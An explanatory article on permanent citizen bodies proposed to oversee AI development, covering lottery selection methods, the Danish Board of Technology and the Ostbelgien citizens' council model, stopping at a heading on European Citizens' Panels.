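# Standing citizen bodies to oversee AI development: proposals, precedents and objections

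## What a standing citizen body is, and why it is proposed for AI

A standing citizen body is a permanent institution in which ordinary people take part in decisions that politicians, officials, experts or companies would otherwise make alone. Members serve limited terms and are usually chosen by lottery. Several writers and organisations now propose such bodies for AI, some of them specifically for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under some proposals, citizens would advise a government. Under others, they would choose the written values that developers train their models to follow, or decide whether a developer may release a model.

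*Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021), an OECD guide for officials, traces the lottery to ancient Athens and the Doge of Venice. Its usual modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group selected by lot that hears evidence, deliberates with the help of facilitators, and makes recommendations or decisions. Deliberating here means weighing evidence to find a position that most members can at least live with, rather than trying to win a debate. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional change. By 2021 the OECD had collected 574 examples of assemblies, juries and similar panels, but permanent ones were rare. Chwalisz's *Reimagining democratic institutions* found that only 14 of the 289 cases in an earlier OECD set belonged to arrangements that law or regular practice kept going.

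### How a draw works

Sortition means choosing people for a public role by lottery. Most people invited to give up several weekends decline, so organisers draw twice. They first invite a large random sample of the population and ask those willing to serve for details such as their age, sex and education. They then draw the panel from these volunteers, using quotas to make it resemble the population. The quotas are needed because the pool of volunteers is typically very skewed, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains.

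Quotas can make a panel resemble the population, but they can also give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. Suppose half the adults in a town are women and 40% have a degree. Organisers post 2,000 invitations for a panel of 20, and 60 people volunteer, of whom 30 are women and 36 have a degree. A simple random draw from the volunteers would seat 12 graduates on average, but the town's proportions call for eight. The organisers therefore set quotas of ten women and eight graduates, and draw at random among the panels that meet both. A graduate who volunteered now has on average an 8 in 36 chance of a seat (about 22%), while a non-graduate has a 12 in 24 chance (50%).

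Even then, the panel only partly resembles the population. A panel of eight male graduates, two men without degrees and ten women without degrees would satisfy both quotas but include no women with degrees. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) similarly notes that quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee seats for young women. Organisers could set a quota for every combination of traits, but five traits with two values each produce 32 combinations, and the panel has only 20 seats.

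Organisers also need a method for drawing among the panels that meet the quotas. The algorithms in use in 2020 did not guarantee each volunteer even a minimum chance of selection, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. Later methods make the chances as equal as the quotas allow. Once the organisers have fixed each volunteer's chance, the algorithms in *Maximally Random Sortition* pick the distribution over panels with the greatest entropy (−Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible panel), which spreads the probability over as many different panels as the constraints permit. This refinement matters more for a body whose rulings would affect powerful companies, since the main attraction of a lottery over appointment is that nobody can steer it.

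The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the draw for a four-day assembly that this Swiss university centre held in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those offered to attend. A weighted draw, with replacements for dropouts, produced a group of 40. People with tertiary education made up 44.0% of respondents, 49.2% of volunteers and 37.5% of the final group, so the draw more than reversed their overrepresentation among volunteers. It only partly corrected the political skew. People who placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% (three people) of the final group.

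Self-selection is a harder limit, because the 40 members came from the 2.5% of invited people who were willing to attend, and quotas cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. The members voted regularly and showed strong civic engagement. The EPFL AI Center takes this as a sign that the group had roots in society, but it could equally reflect self-selection that the quotas did not remove.

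### Four kinds of body

People use "citizens' assembly" loosely for several arrangements. A useful way to distinguish them is by what continues after the assembly answers its first question.

The members of a one-off assembly meet on one subject, report and disband. The Swiss assembly was of this kind. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another, held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States considered the proposals in a Colorado AI law.

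In a permanent assembly with rotating members, the institution and its staff stay in place as the members change. Since 2019, the German-speaking Community of Belgium has had a citizens' council of 24 members, a third of whom leave every six months. Toronto's planning division had a standing panel of 28 residents from 2015 to 2017, then drew a new panel of 32 for the next two years.

Lay seats on a permanent expert board are a more modest arrangement. A few of the board's members come from outside the profession or industry it oversees. These members are usually appointed rather than chosen by lottery, and they share every decision with the specialists.

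Another form is the jury-like panel, a small group that meets for a single decision and then disbands. Only the rule for summoning panels stays in place between decisions. The Citizens' Initiative Review in the United States is close to this model. A randomly selected group studies a ballot measure and writes a statement of the key facts, which is printed in the voters' pamphlet sent to every household.

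The categories overlap. Since December 2019 the Brussels regional parliament has been able to convene, up to three times a year, a committee of 45 residents drawn by lot and 15 of its own members. One of the first three committees dealt with 5G mobile networks. The residents change each time, but the procedure is permanent. A French law of 2011 requires the national ethics committee and parliament to organise public debates and citizen deliberation before any change to the bioethics laws. A government that wanted regular public judgement on AI could therefore get it without a permanent assembly, by passing a law that requires it to consult a citizens' assembly on certain decisions.

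### Four powers

Citizen bodies with the same make-up can have different powers. A body *advises* when it makes recommendations that an authority can refuse, though the authority may have to give its reasons. It *sets the agenda* when it decides which questions a legislature, a regulator or another citizen panel must take up, but not the answers. It makes a *binding decision* when its conclusion takes effect without anyone else's approval. It has a *veto* when it can stop something that others propose, such as the release of an AI model, but cannot put anything in its place.

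One body can hold several of these powers, and some powers suit some bodies better than others. A jury-like panel could veto a release, since that is a single decision at a known time. Agenda-setting makes little sense for a group that will have disbanded before the question it raised comes back. The later comparison covers how these powers have worked in practice.

### The case for permanence

The first argument for a standing body is that decisions about AI go out of date as the systems change. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would choose among model constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow. The choice would stand for two years, but a federal testing body could call the council back sooner if the models' capabilities had advanced beyond what one of the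 constitutions covered. An assembly that met only once, in 2024 for example, could not have done this however well it deliberated, because it would have judged systems that are no longer in use.

A second argument is that a permanent body can ask a year later what became of its advice. The Swiss members presented their 20 proposals "in the hope that they will be well received", but they had little means of following them up, since a university had convened the group and it existed for only four days. Chwalisz observes that most such exercises have depended on political will, with public authorities choosing the topics. In AI, according to *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), the early attempts at public input after the release of ChatGPT struck many as "nice to have", and institutions easily kept them apart from the real decisions. The Belgian council, by contrast, makes sure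 that parliament debates the citizen panels' recommendations and that the responsible committee and minister reply. There is some evidence that this would matter to the people invited. In an online survey across 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, 48.7% named the belief that their view would change nothing as a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions. The sample was young and urban and did not represent any country, so the figure is only suggestive.

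Permanence also gives people time to learn. The Swiss assembly spent the first of its four days on background. Toronto's first panel had four days of training and then eleven full-day meetings over two years, so what members learned about one planning question was still useful for the next. Chwalisz adds that a permanent structure costs less per exercise, because the procedures and staff are already in place. Rotation keeps members from becoming politicians of a sort, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave, so the knowledge that accumulates is mostly held by the secretariat.

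These are good reasons, but the evidence for them is thinner than the confident tone of the policy literature suggests. Chwalisz wrote in 2020 only that permanence can "arguably" raise public trust, and she had few cases to go on. She also belonged to the expert groups that helped design the Belgian and Parisian bodies, so she is very well informed but not quite neutral. Rose goes further and cites Taiwan, where he reports that trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 with the help of new methods of public consultation. The government also changed during those six years, and the figures cannot separate the two effects. Standing bodies can also be neglected. Toronto's panel was paused after its second cohort, pending a review by the planning department.

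### The presumption in favour of existing institutions

An obvious objection is that democracies already have institutions that can oversee AI. Voters choose legislators and can remove them. Regulators act under statutes that courts can enforce, and they employ people who understand the technology. Members of a citizen body answer to no electorate and start without expertise, so anyone who wants to give them power over AI needs to explain what legislators and regulators cannot do.

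Advocates mostly accept the burden. Chwalisz argues that citizen bodies should strengthen the key role of elected legislatures and professional civil servants. Rose suggests that the public should set values and priorities and experts should work out how to put them into effect. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, makes the stronger claim that questions about AI are entirely political, so neither companies, experts nor politicians can settle them alone. That seems right for some questions, such as how much risk a society should accept for how much benefit. It is less clearly right for others, such as whether a given test would detect a dangerous capability, and many decisions about frontier AI involve both kinds.

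Politicians' views are mixed. In a Savanta poll for Carnegie UK's *Poll reveals politicians’ attitudes toward initiatives like citizens’ juries* (2026), 64% of British MPs had worked with a deliberative initiative or would consider it, while significant minorities of elected members thought that such bodies could duplicate their work. MPs who would consider working with an assembly may not be willing to give it any power.

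### What the polls measure

Proponents often point to real public alarm about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year, by The Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News/YouGov, and Fox News.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% |
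| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should stop or slow down development | 55% |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread. Quinnipiac and CBS News polled within days of each other and both offered "stop" and "slow down" as answers, but their totals differed by 22 points. Only Quinnipiac tied those answers to evaluating safety. In the four polls with a party breakdown, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, though in three of them most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast.

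None of the five questions mentions a citizen body, so the answers don't show support for one. A person who thinks that AI is moving too fast may want Congress, a regulator or the companies themselves to act. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polling gives only broad indications of what kind of regulation people would favour. Where pollsters have named an institution, it has tended to be a conventional one. An Ada Lovelace Institute survey found 89% support in Britain for an independent AI regulator, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory schemes, none of which included a citizen body. Respondents preferred government authority to company self-regulation by only about three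 percentage points, compared with twelve for safety over innovation, and respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation.

Some surveys ask more directly about public involvement in AI. TechRound reports that 52% of respondents in Britain wanted the public involved before AI enters public services, while 20% would leave the matter to technical specialists. In an American survey by Fathom, 43% called community input in AI decisions "very important", which ranked it near the bottom of the items listed. However, "involvement" and "input" could mean a comment form rather than a standing citizen body.

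The Pew Research Center found that about three-quarters or more of people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany thought it important for their government to create citizens' assemblies, though the question did not refer to AI. A poll in France, Germany, Britain and Italy is the most relevant to whether such bodies should be permanent. Two-thirds supported using them on national issues, but only about 30% wanted them to complement parliament's work systematically, according to the summary in *Significant support in European countries for citizen assemblies* (2021) on the sortition blog Equality by Lot.

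Pilet et al. (2020) surveyed 15 European countries and found more support among people with less education, a low sense of their own political competence and a dislike of elites. In the Swiss draw, volunteers had more education than the people who only answered the questionnaire. The two studies cover different places and years, but they suggest that a standing body on AI would have to recruit hardest among the people who most like the idea.

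## The Danish Board of Technology

From the mid-1980s until 2012, the Danish state paid for a Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) that brought ordinary people into debates about new technologies. The Board worked in technology assessment, which studies how a technology may affect society to help politicians and the public decide what to do about it. It specialised in participatory technology assessment, in which citizens carry out part of the assessment themselves. The Board was a permanent body that organised temporary citizen panels. Ministers and organisations appointed its members, and it used a lottery only to select citizens for the panels.

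### From a trial to a permanent institution

A law of 6 June 1985 created the first Board under the Ministry of Education, according to a research proposal put before the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 1986). The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, dates the Board's start to 1986 and describes it as time-limited. When parliament debated a bill to make the Board permanent, the research minister, Frank Jensen, recalled that it had at first lacked the broad political support such a body needs, and that parliament had put off revising the law year after year (Folketinget, 1995). A committee of nine MPs helped to find the Board's members and was supposed to connect the Board with parliament. Even supporters of the Board thought this committee had worked badly, and one of them, Elsebeth Gerner Nielsen,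 likened it to an appendix.

The new Act, of 14 June 1995, made the Board a self-governing institution. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that later repealed the Act, reprints it in full. The minister chose the chair and three of the ten other members. Unions, employers, local authorities, the research councils and other organisations nominated the rest, and MPs could not serve. The Board set its own tasks and chose its own methods, with an emphasis on methods that directly involve individual members of the public. A separate council of up to 50 representatives, most of them from organisations, met twice a year to discuss the Board's work and suggest new projects. The Board had to report to parliament and the public once a year. Parliament had no duty to respond, and it set the Board's grant each year in the finance act.

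Several speakers in 1995 worried that the minister would have too much influence. Kim Behnke of the right-wing Progress Party argued that the Board must be free to look into the research minister's own affairs. Bruno Jerup of the left-wing Red-Green Alliance wanted to forbid gifts to the Board, and warned that a minister could steer it with extra grants for favoured tasks. Kjeld Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party thought the whole reform a mistake. He believed that the old Board had been effective because it belonged to parliament, which made people see it as neutral towards the ministries, and that the bill cut its link to parliament.

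Møller's party eventually supported the bill to preserve broad support for the Board. Only the Progress Party's member recommended rejecting it, according to the committee report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om Teknologirådet* (1995). The government had set aside 10 million kroner a year and expected the Board to spend about a third of its budget on public education.

### How a consensus conference works

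The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes a joint report. According to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, the Board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, with citizens drawn by lot.

A 1994 British conference on plant biotechnology followed the Danish method, and Times Higher Education described its stages. The Science Museum and a research council recruited 16 lay people of different ages and backgrounds from across the country. The panel worked intensively over two weekends to formulate seven key questions, then debated them with experts for three days in front of the public and the press. Under this method, lay members choose the questions, as officials or politicians do in an ordinary hearing, once they have learned enough to ask good ones. They therefore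 control what the hearing covers, but not what an authority does afterwards.

The last stage is the report. The Board's conference on gene therapy, held in a Copenhagen theatre from 22 to 25 September 1995, had a panel of 11, according to Participedia. The panel had to consider, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* contains the final document, which the lay members wrote themselves, and papers by the experts. The Board offered it as a contribution to decisions that parliament and researchers were about to make. In the 1995 debate, Gerner Nielsen mentioned that the Board had recently held conferences on farming, energy technology and a citizen's identity card in a hall of the parliament building.

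A panel of 11 or 16 people is too small to mirror a country's population, as a citizens' assembly tries to do. Even the Swiss assembly on AI, with 40 members, only partly managed it. A consensus conference therefore has a weak claim to speak for the population. Its value lies more in the questions that people without a stake in the technology think to ask, and in the reasons they give after hearing the answers.

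Such a small group also depends heavily on the experts it hears. Behnke complained in 1995 that the Board had too often invited speakers who broadly agreed, so everyone knew beforehand how a conference would end. Møller replied that the conferences he had attended included people with very different opinions, and that parliament had often been able to join in the preparations but had made poor use of the chance. Neither man offered a count of speakers, so the dispute rests on their impressions. But the objection would be stronger for frontier AI, because many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them.

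### The 1987 conference on gene technology

The first consensus conference discussed gene technology in industry and agriculture while parliament was considering a large research programme in the same field. Denmark had already passed a law in 1986 banning the release of genetically engineered organisms except in special cases approved by the environment minister, as The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported. That November, the education minister, Bertel Haarder, proposed a biotechnology research programme on which the government planned to spend 500 million kroner.

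The Board published the panel's final document as *Genteknologi i industri og landbrug* (cited in Klüver 1998, *Consensus conferences and technological animals*). In parliament's final debate on the programme, on 21 May 1987, Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists described the conference that the Board had just held (Folketinget 1987). She said the participants had not agreed about gene technology but shared a sense of doubt, having met many unanswered questions and much confusion among researchers and industry representatives. She concluded that parliament should not fund the programme until there had been a proper public debate, and she wanted money reserved for critical research into its ethical and ecological consequences.

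The parties that backed the programme attached amendments and conditions, which appear in the committee report of 7 May, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987). Researchers could not receive support for experiments in the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals, but they could still get money for work on animal cells. The Board was to administer 3 million kroner in 1987 for public information and technology assessment, and the committee promised 6 million for 1988 and further increases after that. Møller, who chaired the committee, admitted that he had failed to get earmarked funds for ecological research through a parliament with a right-of-centre majority.

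Later accounts credit the conference with the decision to keep public money out of animal gene technology, but the dates make this uncertain. The committee's report already included the exclusion two weeks before Olesen spoke of the conference, which had only just taken place, so the committee may have settled the matter before the panel reported. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, gave another explanation. She said that MPs at countless meetings around the country had met audiences who were terrified by the idea of fantasy animals, and that the delay in passing the programme had given parliament time to discuss the problem. It is more likely that the same public unease led to both the conference and the exclusion than that the lay panel changed the programme on its own. The clearest gain for public participation was the money, which gave the Board a leading role in the national debate on biotechnology.

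### How much influence the Board had

A good test of the Board's influence would compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The closest anyone came to this in the 1995 debate was an argument based on the European Community's regular surveys of knowledge and attitudes in all its member states. According to Møller, the Danes had at first resembled the Germans and the Dutch, but had since become the best informed about technology. They were as critical of it as the Germans, and had considerable trust in the authorities. He gave the Board much of the credit, and thought it had also helped Danish companies, because they met less resistance than their German competitors.

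Comparing repeated surveys across countries is a sensible way to approach the question. But Denmark also differed from its neighbours in other ways, such as having its own gene law and a strong tradition of adult education, and Møller quoted no figures that could separate the effects of these from the Board's. The Progress Party's comment in the 1995 committee report is more persuasive because the party objected to making taxpayers finance technology assessment. It still thought it reasonable to give the Board part of the credit for many people feeling less estranged from new technology than they had ten years earlier.

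The Board's influence on policy is harder to establish. Møller claimed that a Board hearing on the mapping of the human genome had led to legislation. Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), the Board's reply to the draft closure bill, lists other examples. It is dated 2 January 2011, evidently a slip for 2012. The examples include early warnings of a steep rise in oil prices, reports on public IT systems that had saved a great deal of money, and work on chemicals that the Board said had led to the European Union's REACH law. The Board faced closure, so it had a strong motive to claim as much as it could. The list does not trace any of these successes to a panel of citizens. The Board also produced expert analyses and brought interest groups together, so evidence that it influenced policy would not by itself show that consensus conferences did.

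The Board asked the government's research agency for an international evaluation in 2010 and again in 2011, because the Act was by then 15 years old. In its reply to the draft closure bill, the Board proposed holding an evaluation in 2012, which it expected to support keeping the Board but also to call for changes. Neither the bill nor the committee's report on it cites any evaluation.

### Why parliament closed it

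The decision to close the Board was part of a deal on research funding. On 15 November 2011, all the parties in the governing coalition and the main opposition agreed to increase the research reserve for 2012, a pool of public research money, by 300 million kroner to 986 million. Ending the Board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner in 2011, was one of several ways to pay for this. The government expected closing the Board to save about 10 million kroner a year, or about 3% of the increase.

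The Board's council of representatives learned of the decision the next day from an email, *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet* (Klüver 2011), signed by Klüver as head of the secretariat and by the Board's chair and deputy chair. They reported a rumour, which they treated as uncertain, that the negotiators had thought they were taking away only the basic grant, and that parliament would buy services from the Board instead. The rumour suggests how little attention a small body may get in a negotiation over a much larger sum.

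In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), the research minister, Morten Østergaard, told parliament that closing the Board was a necessary change of priorities and not a criticism of its work. According to the environmental group NOAH, the same ministry also justified the closure by saying that the Board had mainly arranged conferences in the parliament building in recent years. NOAH replied that the Board had also run an exercise on climate change with 4,000 people in 38 countries. The parliamentary committee's report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), praises the Board's independence, impartiality and fresh thinking but recommends passing the closure bill without amendment.

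These documents contain no sign that politicians were punishing the Board for unwelcome advice. It lost its grant because every party preferred to spend the money on research. This makes the case more worrying for anyone designing a standing citizen body, because the legal protections of 1995 did not cover that danger. They prevented ministers from dictating the Board's agenda or methods, but parliament still had to approve its funding every year. Inflation had already reduced what the Board could do, since its 2011 grant was nominally about the same as in 1995, mostly because of a large cut in 2001.

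Møller's 1995 warning looks better in hindsight, and the Board itself approached parliament about closer ties in November 2011. Closer ties probably would not have saved it, though, because the parties that agreed the cut also controlled parliament. A grant fixed for several years would have protected it better, at least against a deal made in a single budget round.

The Danish Council of Ethics kept its statute. The closure bill changed the Council's Act only by deleting the Board from the list of bodies the Council cooperates with. Møller had pointed out in 1995 that the Council's task was to make recommendations, whereas the Board's was to create debate. Formal advice may be easier to defend in a budget negotiation than better public discussion, whose benefits are diffuse and hard to trace, but two bodies in one country are too few to establish that.

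### Life as a foundation

In January 2012, the Board suggested that it could continue as a public-purpose foundation that earned its income commercially. According to EPTA, the foundation took over on 20 June 2012. The state contributed to its starting capital but refused a regular subsidy. The Danish Ministry of Science, Innovation and Higher Education explained that a fixed grant would defeat the purpose of closing the Board, which was to free up money for research. Parliament could buy the foundation's services under the ordinary public procurement rules.

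The Board had built up outside funding since 2001, and in 2011 it signed European Union contracts worth 13 million kroner, more than its state grant. But it had used the grant for projects that its own board selected from an annual call for ideas, whether or not anyone with a stake in the subject wanted to pay. The foundation starts projects at the request of outside bodies. EPTA describes meetings at which the foundation looks for topics, partners and funding together, and rules that keep projects independent of those who pay for them. Such rules can protect the findings of a study once somebody has commissioned it, but they can't get a study started if no one is willing to fund it.

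In April 2026 the foundation's website still offered public participation among its services, alongside project management and policy recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology's *Partners* lists the Danish parliament, the European Parliament and the European Commission. A government that wanted a citizen panel on AI could therefore hire an organisation with decades of experience running them. But in 2012 Denmark gave up a public body that could call such a panel on its own initiative, including on a question that neither the government nor the companies wanted to raise.

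## Permanent citizens' assemblies in Eastern Belgium, Paris and the EU

In 2019 the German-speaking Community of Belgium (Ostbelgien, or East Belgium) gave citizens a stronger role than the Danish Board of Technology had. A council of citizens drawn by lot decides what larger groups of citizens will discuss, and parliament must debate the results and reply. Paris has adapted the model for a city. The European Commission regularly convenes citizen panels but has no legal duty to do so.

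### How the Ostbelgien model works

The Community has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, but Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* likens it to a German state because it can pass its own laws. Its powers include health and education. On 25 February 2019 all the parties in its parliament voted to establish the new bodies by decree (in Belgium, a law that a region or community passes), according to OIDP's *The Ostbelgien Model*, an entry in an international collection of participation projects.

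The permanent part is the Citizens' Council (Bürgerrat). Its 24 members all come from earlier citizens' assemblies, so they know from experience what an assembly can manage when they set its agenda. Under the original decree, they served for 18 months. According to Clarenne's (2023) legal analysis of the decree, *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*, the council could choose one to three topics a year. Two of its own members, a party group in parliament, the government or 100 citizens could propose a topic. Topics had to respect fundamental rights and normally fall within the Community's powers.

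The council also writes the exact question for each assembly, fixes its size, length, programme and budget, and selects moderators and experts. It asked the first assembly how to improve conditions for care workers and the people they look after. Council members then stay out of the discussions. An employee of parliament, the permanent secretary, handles the daily work but takes instructions from the council.

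Each assembly (Bürgerversammlung) has 25 to 50 members. Any resident aged 16 or over who holds no public office may take part. According to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*, the secretariat sent out 1,000 invitations for an assembly on housing, which met six times between October 2021 and February 2022. OIDP reports that about 10% of people accept an invitation, so 1,000 invitations would produce about 100 volunteers. That is a higher rate than in the Swiss assembly on AI, where 2.5% of those invited offered to attend, but 100 people are a small pool for filling up to 50 seats while meeting quotas for age, sex, education and place of residence.

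Parliament's duties begin when the assembly reports. The Bureau, where the party groups settle parliament's agenda, sends the recommendations to a committee, which has to discuss them in public with members of the assembly and the responsible ministers. The committee then writes an opinion on each recommendation, saying whether and how the authorities should carry it out, and must give separate reasons for every refusal. It discusses these opinions with the citizens and, within a year of that discussion, meets them again in public to review progress.

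The whole procedure is slow. The sixth assembly's recommendations, on teaching emotional skills in schools, reached the Parliament of the German-speaking Community on 19 November 2024. The parliament's timeline of the committee's work, *Ausschuss IV*, records a third public meeting on 5 February 2026 and a final vote in the full chamber on 30 March, more than 16 months after the recommendations arrived. But citizens get their first answer much sooner. The seventh assembly made recommendations on ageing in November 2025, and the committees' opinion on them came before a meeting on 4 March 2026, according to the parliament.

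### What changed after five years

Researchers at the Belgian university UCLouvain have observed the model from the beginning. In *The Ostbelgien Model* (2025), Velghe, Bottin and colleagues report that politicians often found the early recommendations too vague to turn into law, or pointed out that the proposed measures already existed in some form. In response, the organisers encouraged citizens to explain the reasons for each proposal in more detail. With those reasons, a lawmaker who can't use the exact wording may still be able to act on the underlying idea.

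Parliament also amended the decree to drop the requirement for 100 signatures, which proposals from the public had rarely met, so any resident can now suggest a topic. It replaced the one to three assemblies a year with five per parliamentary term, or about one a year, because the staff and the council could not follow up several sets of recommendations at once. Administrative capacity therefore limited how often assemblies could be held, even in a place with one small parliament and few competing bodies.

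Another amendment gave politicians more control over the agenda. Pesch reported for the local broadcaster BRF that at least one topic must now come from the Bureau, although the council may choose from three suggestions. All the parties supported the changes. Parliament is more likely to use advice it has requested, and the citizens' advice may arrive before ministers have settled a policy. But questions that politicians would rather avoid may not be chosen, especially with only five assemblies in a term. Velghe and colleagues cautiously welcome the change and recommend monitoring how much influence parliament gains over the agenda.

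The council has, by contrast, taken on a larger role in following up recommendations. The decree originally entitled it only to written information about progress. In practice, its representatives now arrange informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs, and sit in on committee meetings to make sure politicians have understood what the citizens meant. Only a council that outlives each assembly could do this. It probably also depends on the region's small size, since a handful of volunteers can keep in touch with a government that serves 80,000 people.

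### A duty to reply with an uncertain legal basis

The obligation to debate and answer the recommendations is the clearest difference between the Ostbelgien model and an ordinary consultation, and the part of the model most open to legal challenge. Article 33 of the Belgian constitution requires public powers to be exercised as the constitution lays down, and the constitution gives unelected citizens no role in making laws. The drafters of the decree concluded that they could not let assemblies take binding decisions. They also avoided consulting the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation, because they feared an opinion that would end the project.

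In December 2020, the Council of State examined a Walloon draft inspired by the Ostbelgien decree. It found that the Walloon assemblies would not exercise public power, partly because they could only make recommendations and partly because the draft did not oblige parliament to debate them. The second reason does not apply to the Ostbelgien decree, which obliges parliament to debate recommendations and give reasons for its response. That makes it harder to argue that the Ostbelgien assemblies exercise no public power.

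Clarenne considers the decree defensible because these duties barely affect parliament's freedom to legislate, but he would prefer to amend the constitution to remove the doubt. A court would be less likely to reject a duty placed in parliament's own rules of procedure, but that duty would be weaker because parliament could withdraw it.

A decree was also necessary so that the permanent secretary could get names and addresses for the lottery from the population registers. Privacy law would not have allowed this without a basis in legislation. A company or international organisation that wanted to draw its own panel would have to find another way to reach the population, or persuade each government to help.

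### What became of the recommendations

The best available numbers come from parliament's report on the first four assemblies. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, a summary on a German website that promotes citizens' assemblies, says parliament adopted 41 recommendations, in full or in modified form, that led to action or shaped its decisions. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care had an effect, as did 20 proposals on housing. Those 20 are 44% of the housing proposals if the 45 ideas in Mehr Demokratie's title are all of them.

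Some of the changes are substantial. The government created a scholarship for nursing students and trainees in other occupations with shortages, set staffing standards for care homes, and raised pay in the sector by an average of about 12%. Every residential care centre now has a relatives' council. After the assembly on inclusive education, parliament passed a law in 2022 to establish an advisory board for people with disabilities. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) also reports a ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025. One group of citizens had proposed a partial ban, and a later group had proposed a total ban.

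These figures do not measure the assemblies' effect on policy. The committees that answered the recommendations also judged the results, and they had reason to be generous. When parliament adopted a recommendation in modified form, it may have removed the part that mattered to the citizens. And a government short of nurses had its own reasons to raise their pay. Isolating an assembly's effect would require comparing the Community with similar places that had no assembly, to see whether their governments also raised care workers' pay or banned phones at about the same time.

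The relatives' councils are stronger evidence of citizens' influence than the pay rise, because a government trying to recruit nurses would have had less reason to think of them. In general, specific and slightly unexpected measures are better evidence of that influence than expensive ones.

Most accounts of the model also come from people close to it. Anna Stuers, the permanent secretary, reports that citizens felt politicians took them seriously and that committees explained their refusals in detail. In *Institutionalizing citizens' assemblies in Belgium*, Reuchamps discloses that he helped design the model, and he also co-wrote the UCLouvain review with five others. That review openly describes the early problems, which makes it more credible, but it does not measure how many recommendations parliament adopted, how many members dropped out or how many residents had heard of the assemblies.

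In *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025), a study for the parliament of Luxembourg, El Herfi, Kies and Paulis compared eight permanent or recurring bodies in Belgium, France, Germany, Austria and the EU. They judged Eastern Belgium's the most firmly integrated into law and politics, and concluded that well-integrated bodies can have tangible effects on policy. But they found that the influence of all such bodies depends heavily on political commitment. Even where politicians have a duty to reply to recommendations, they can give good reasons for not acting on them.

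In an Ostbelgien parliament debate on the assembly on integrating immigrants, one speaker warned that the citizens' dialogue was not a way to have every wish granted. According to BRF, Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist member who had previously taken part in the dialogue as a citizen, said that parliament could not carry out every recommendation or always act within a year. She wanted the government to keep informing citizens after the official year of follow-up ended.

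### Paris and the other Belgian parliaments

Paris has a permanent Citizens' Assembly and is one of several cities, including Aachen, Lüneburg and Brussels, that have adopted a modified form of the Ostbelgien model. Like the original, a city assembly has the important advantage that it can direct its proposals to a single elected council with power over the matter. It is less intimate, because very few residents in a city of two million will ever know a member.

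The parliaments in Brussels and Wallonia instead use committees that combine politicians and citizens. In Brussels, both the regional parliament and the smaller French-speaking parliament hold them, and the French-speaking parliament's committees have 12 politicians and 36 citizens. Reuchamps counts six committees in the two Brussels parliaments between 2019 and 2024, on subjects that included homelessness and noise. Wallonia's committees have 10 politicians and 30 citizens. The first met from October 2023 to February 2024 to consider how to involve citizens permanently, and took the Ostbelgien model as its main inspiration.

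Mixed committees are attractive for a technical subject such as AI because the politicians hear the same experts as the citizens, so they can't later dismiss a recommendation by saying the citizens misunderstood the evidence. But experienced politicians may dominate the discussion, and the citizens have no council of their own to choose topics or chase up replies.

A law that only permits assemblies does little to ensure that they continue. In 2023 Belgium's federal House of Representatives passed a law allowing mixed committees and citizen panels, but it had convened neither by the June 2024 election, though it had little time to do so. Velghe and colleagues believe that the Ostbelgien decree secured the dialogue's survival beyond elections by making the assemblies compulsory, and doubt that the same is true in Brussels or Wallonia. However, a legal requirement may not be enough, since a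 statute did not save the Danish Board of Technology.

### The European Citizens' Panels

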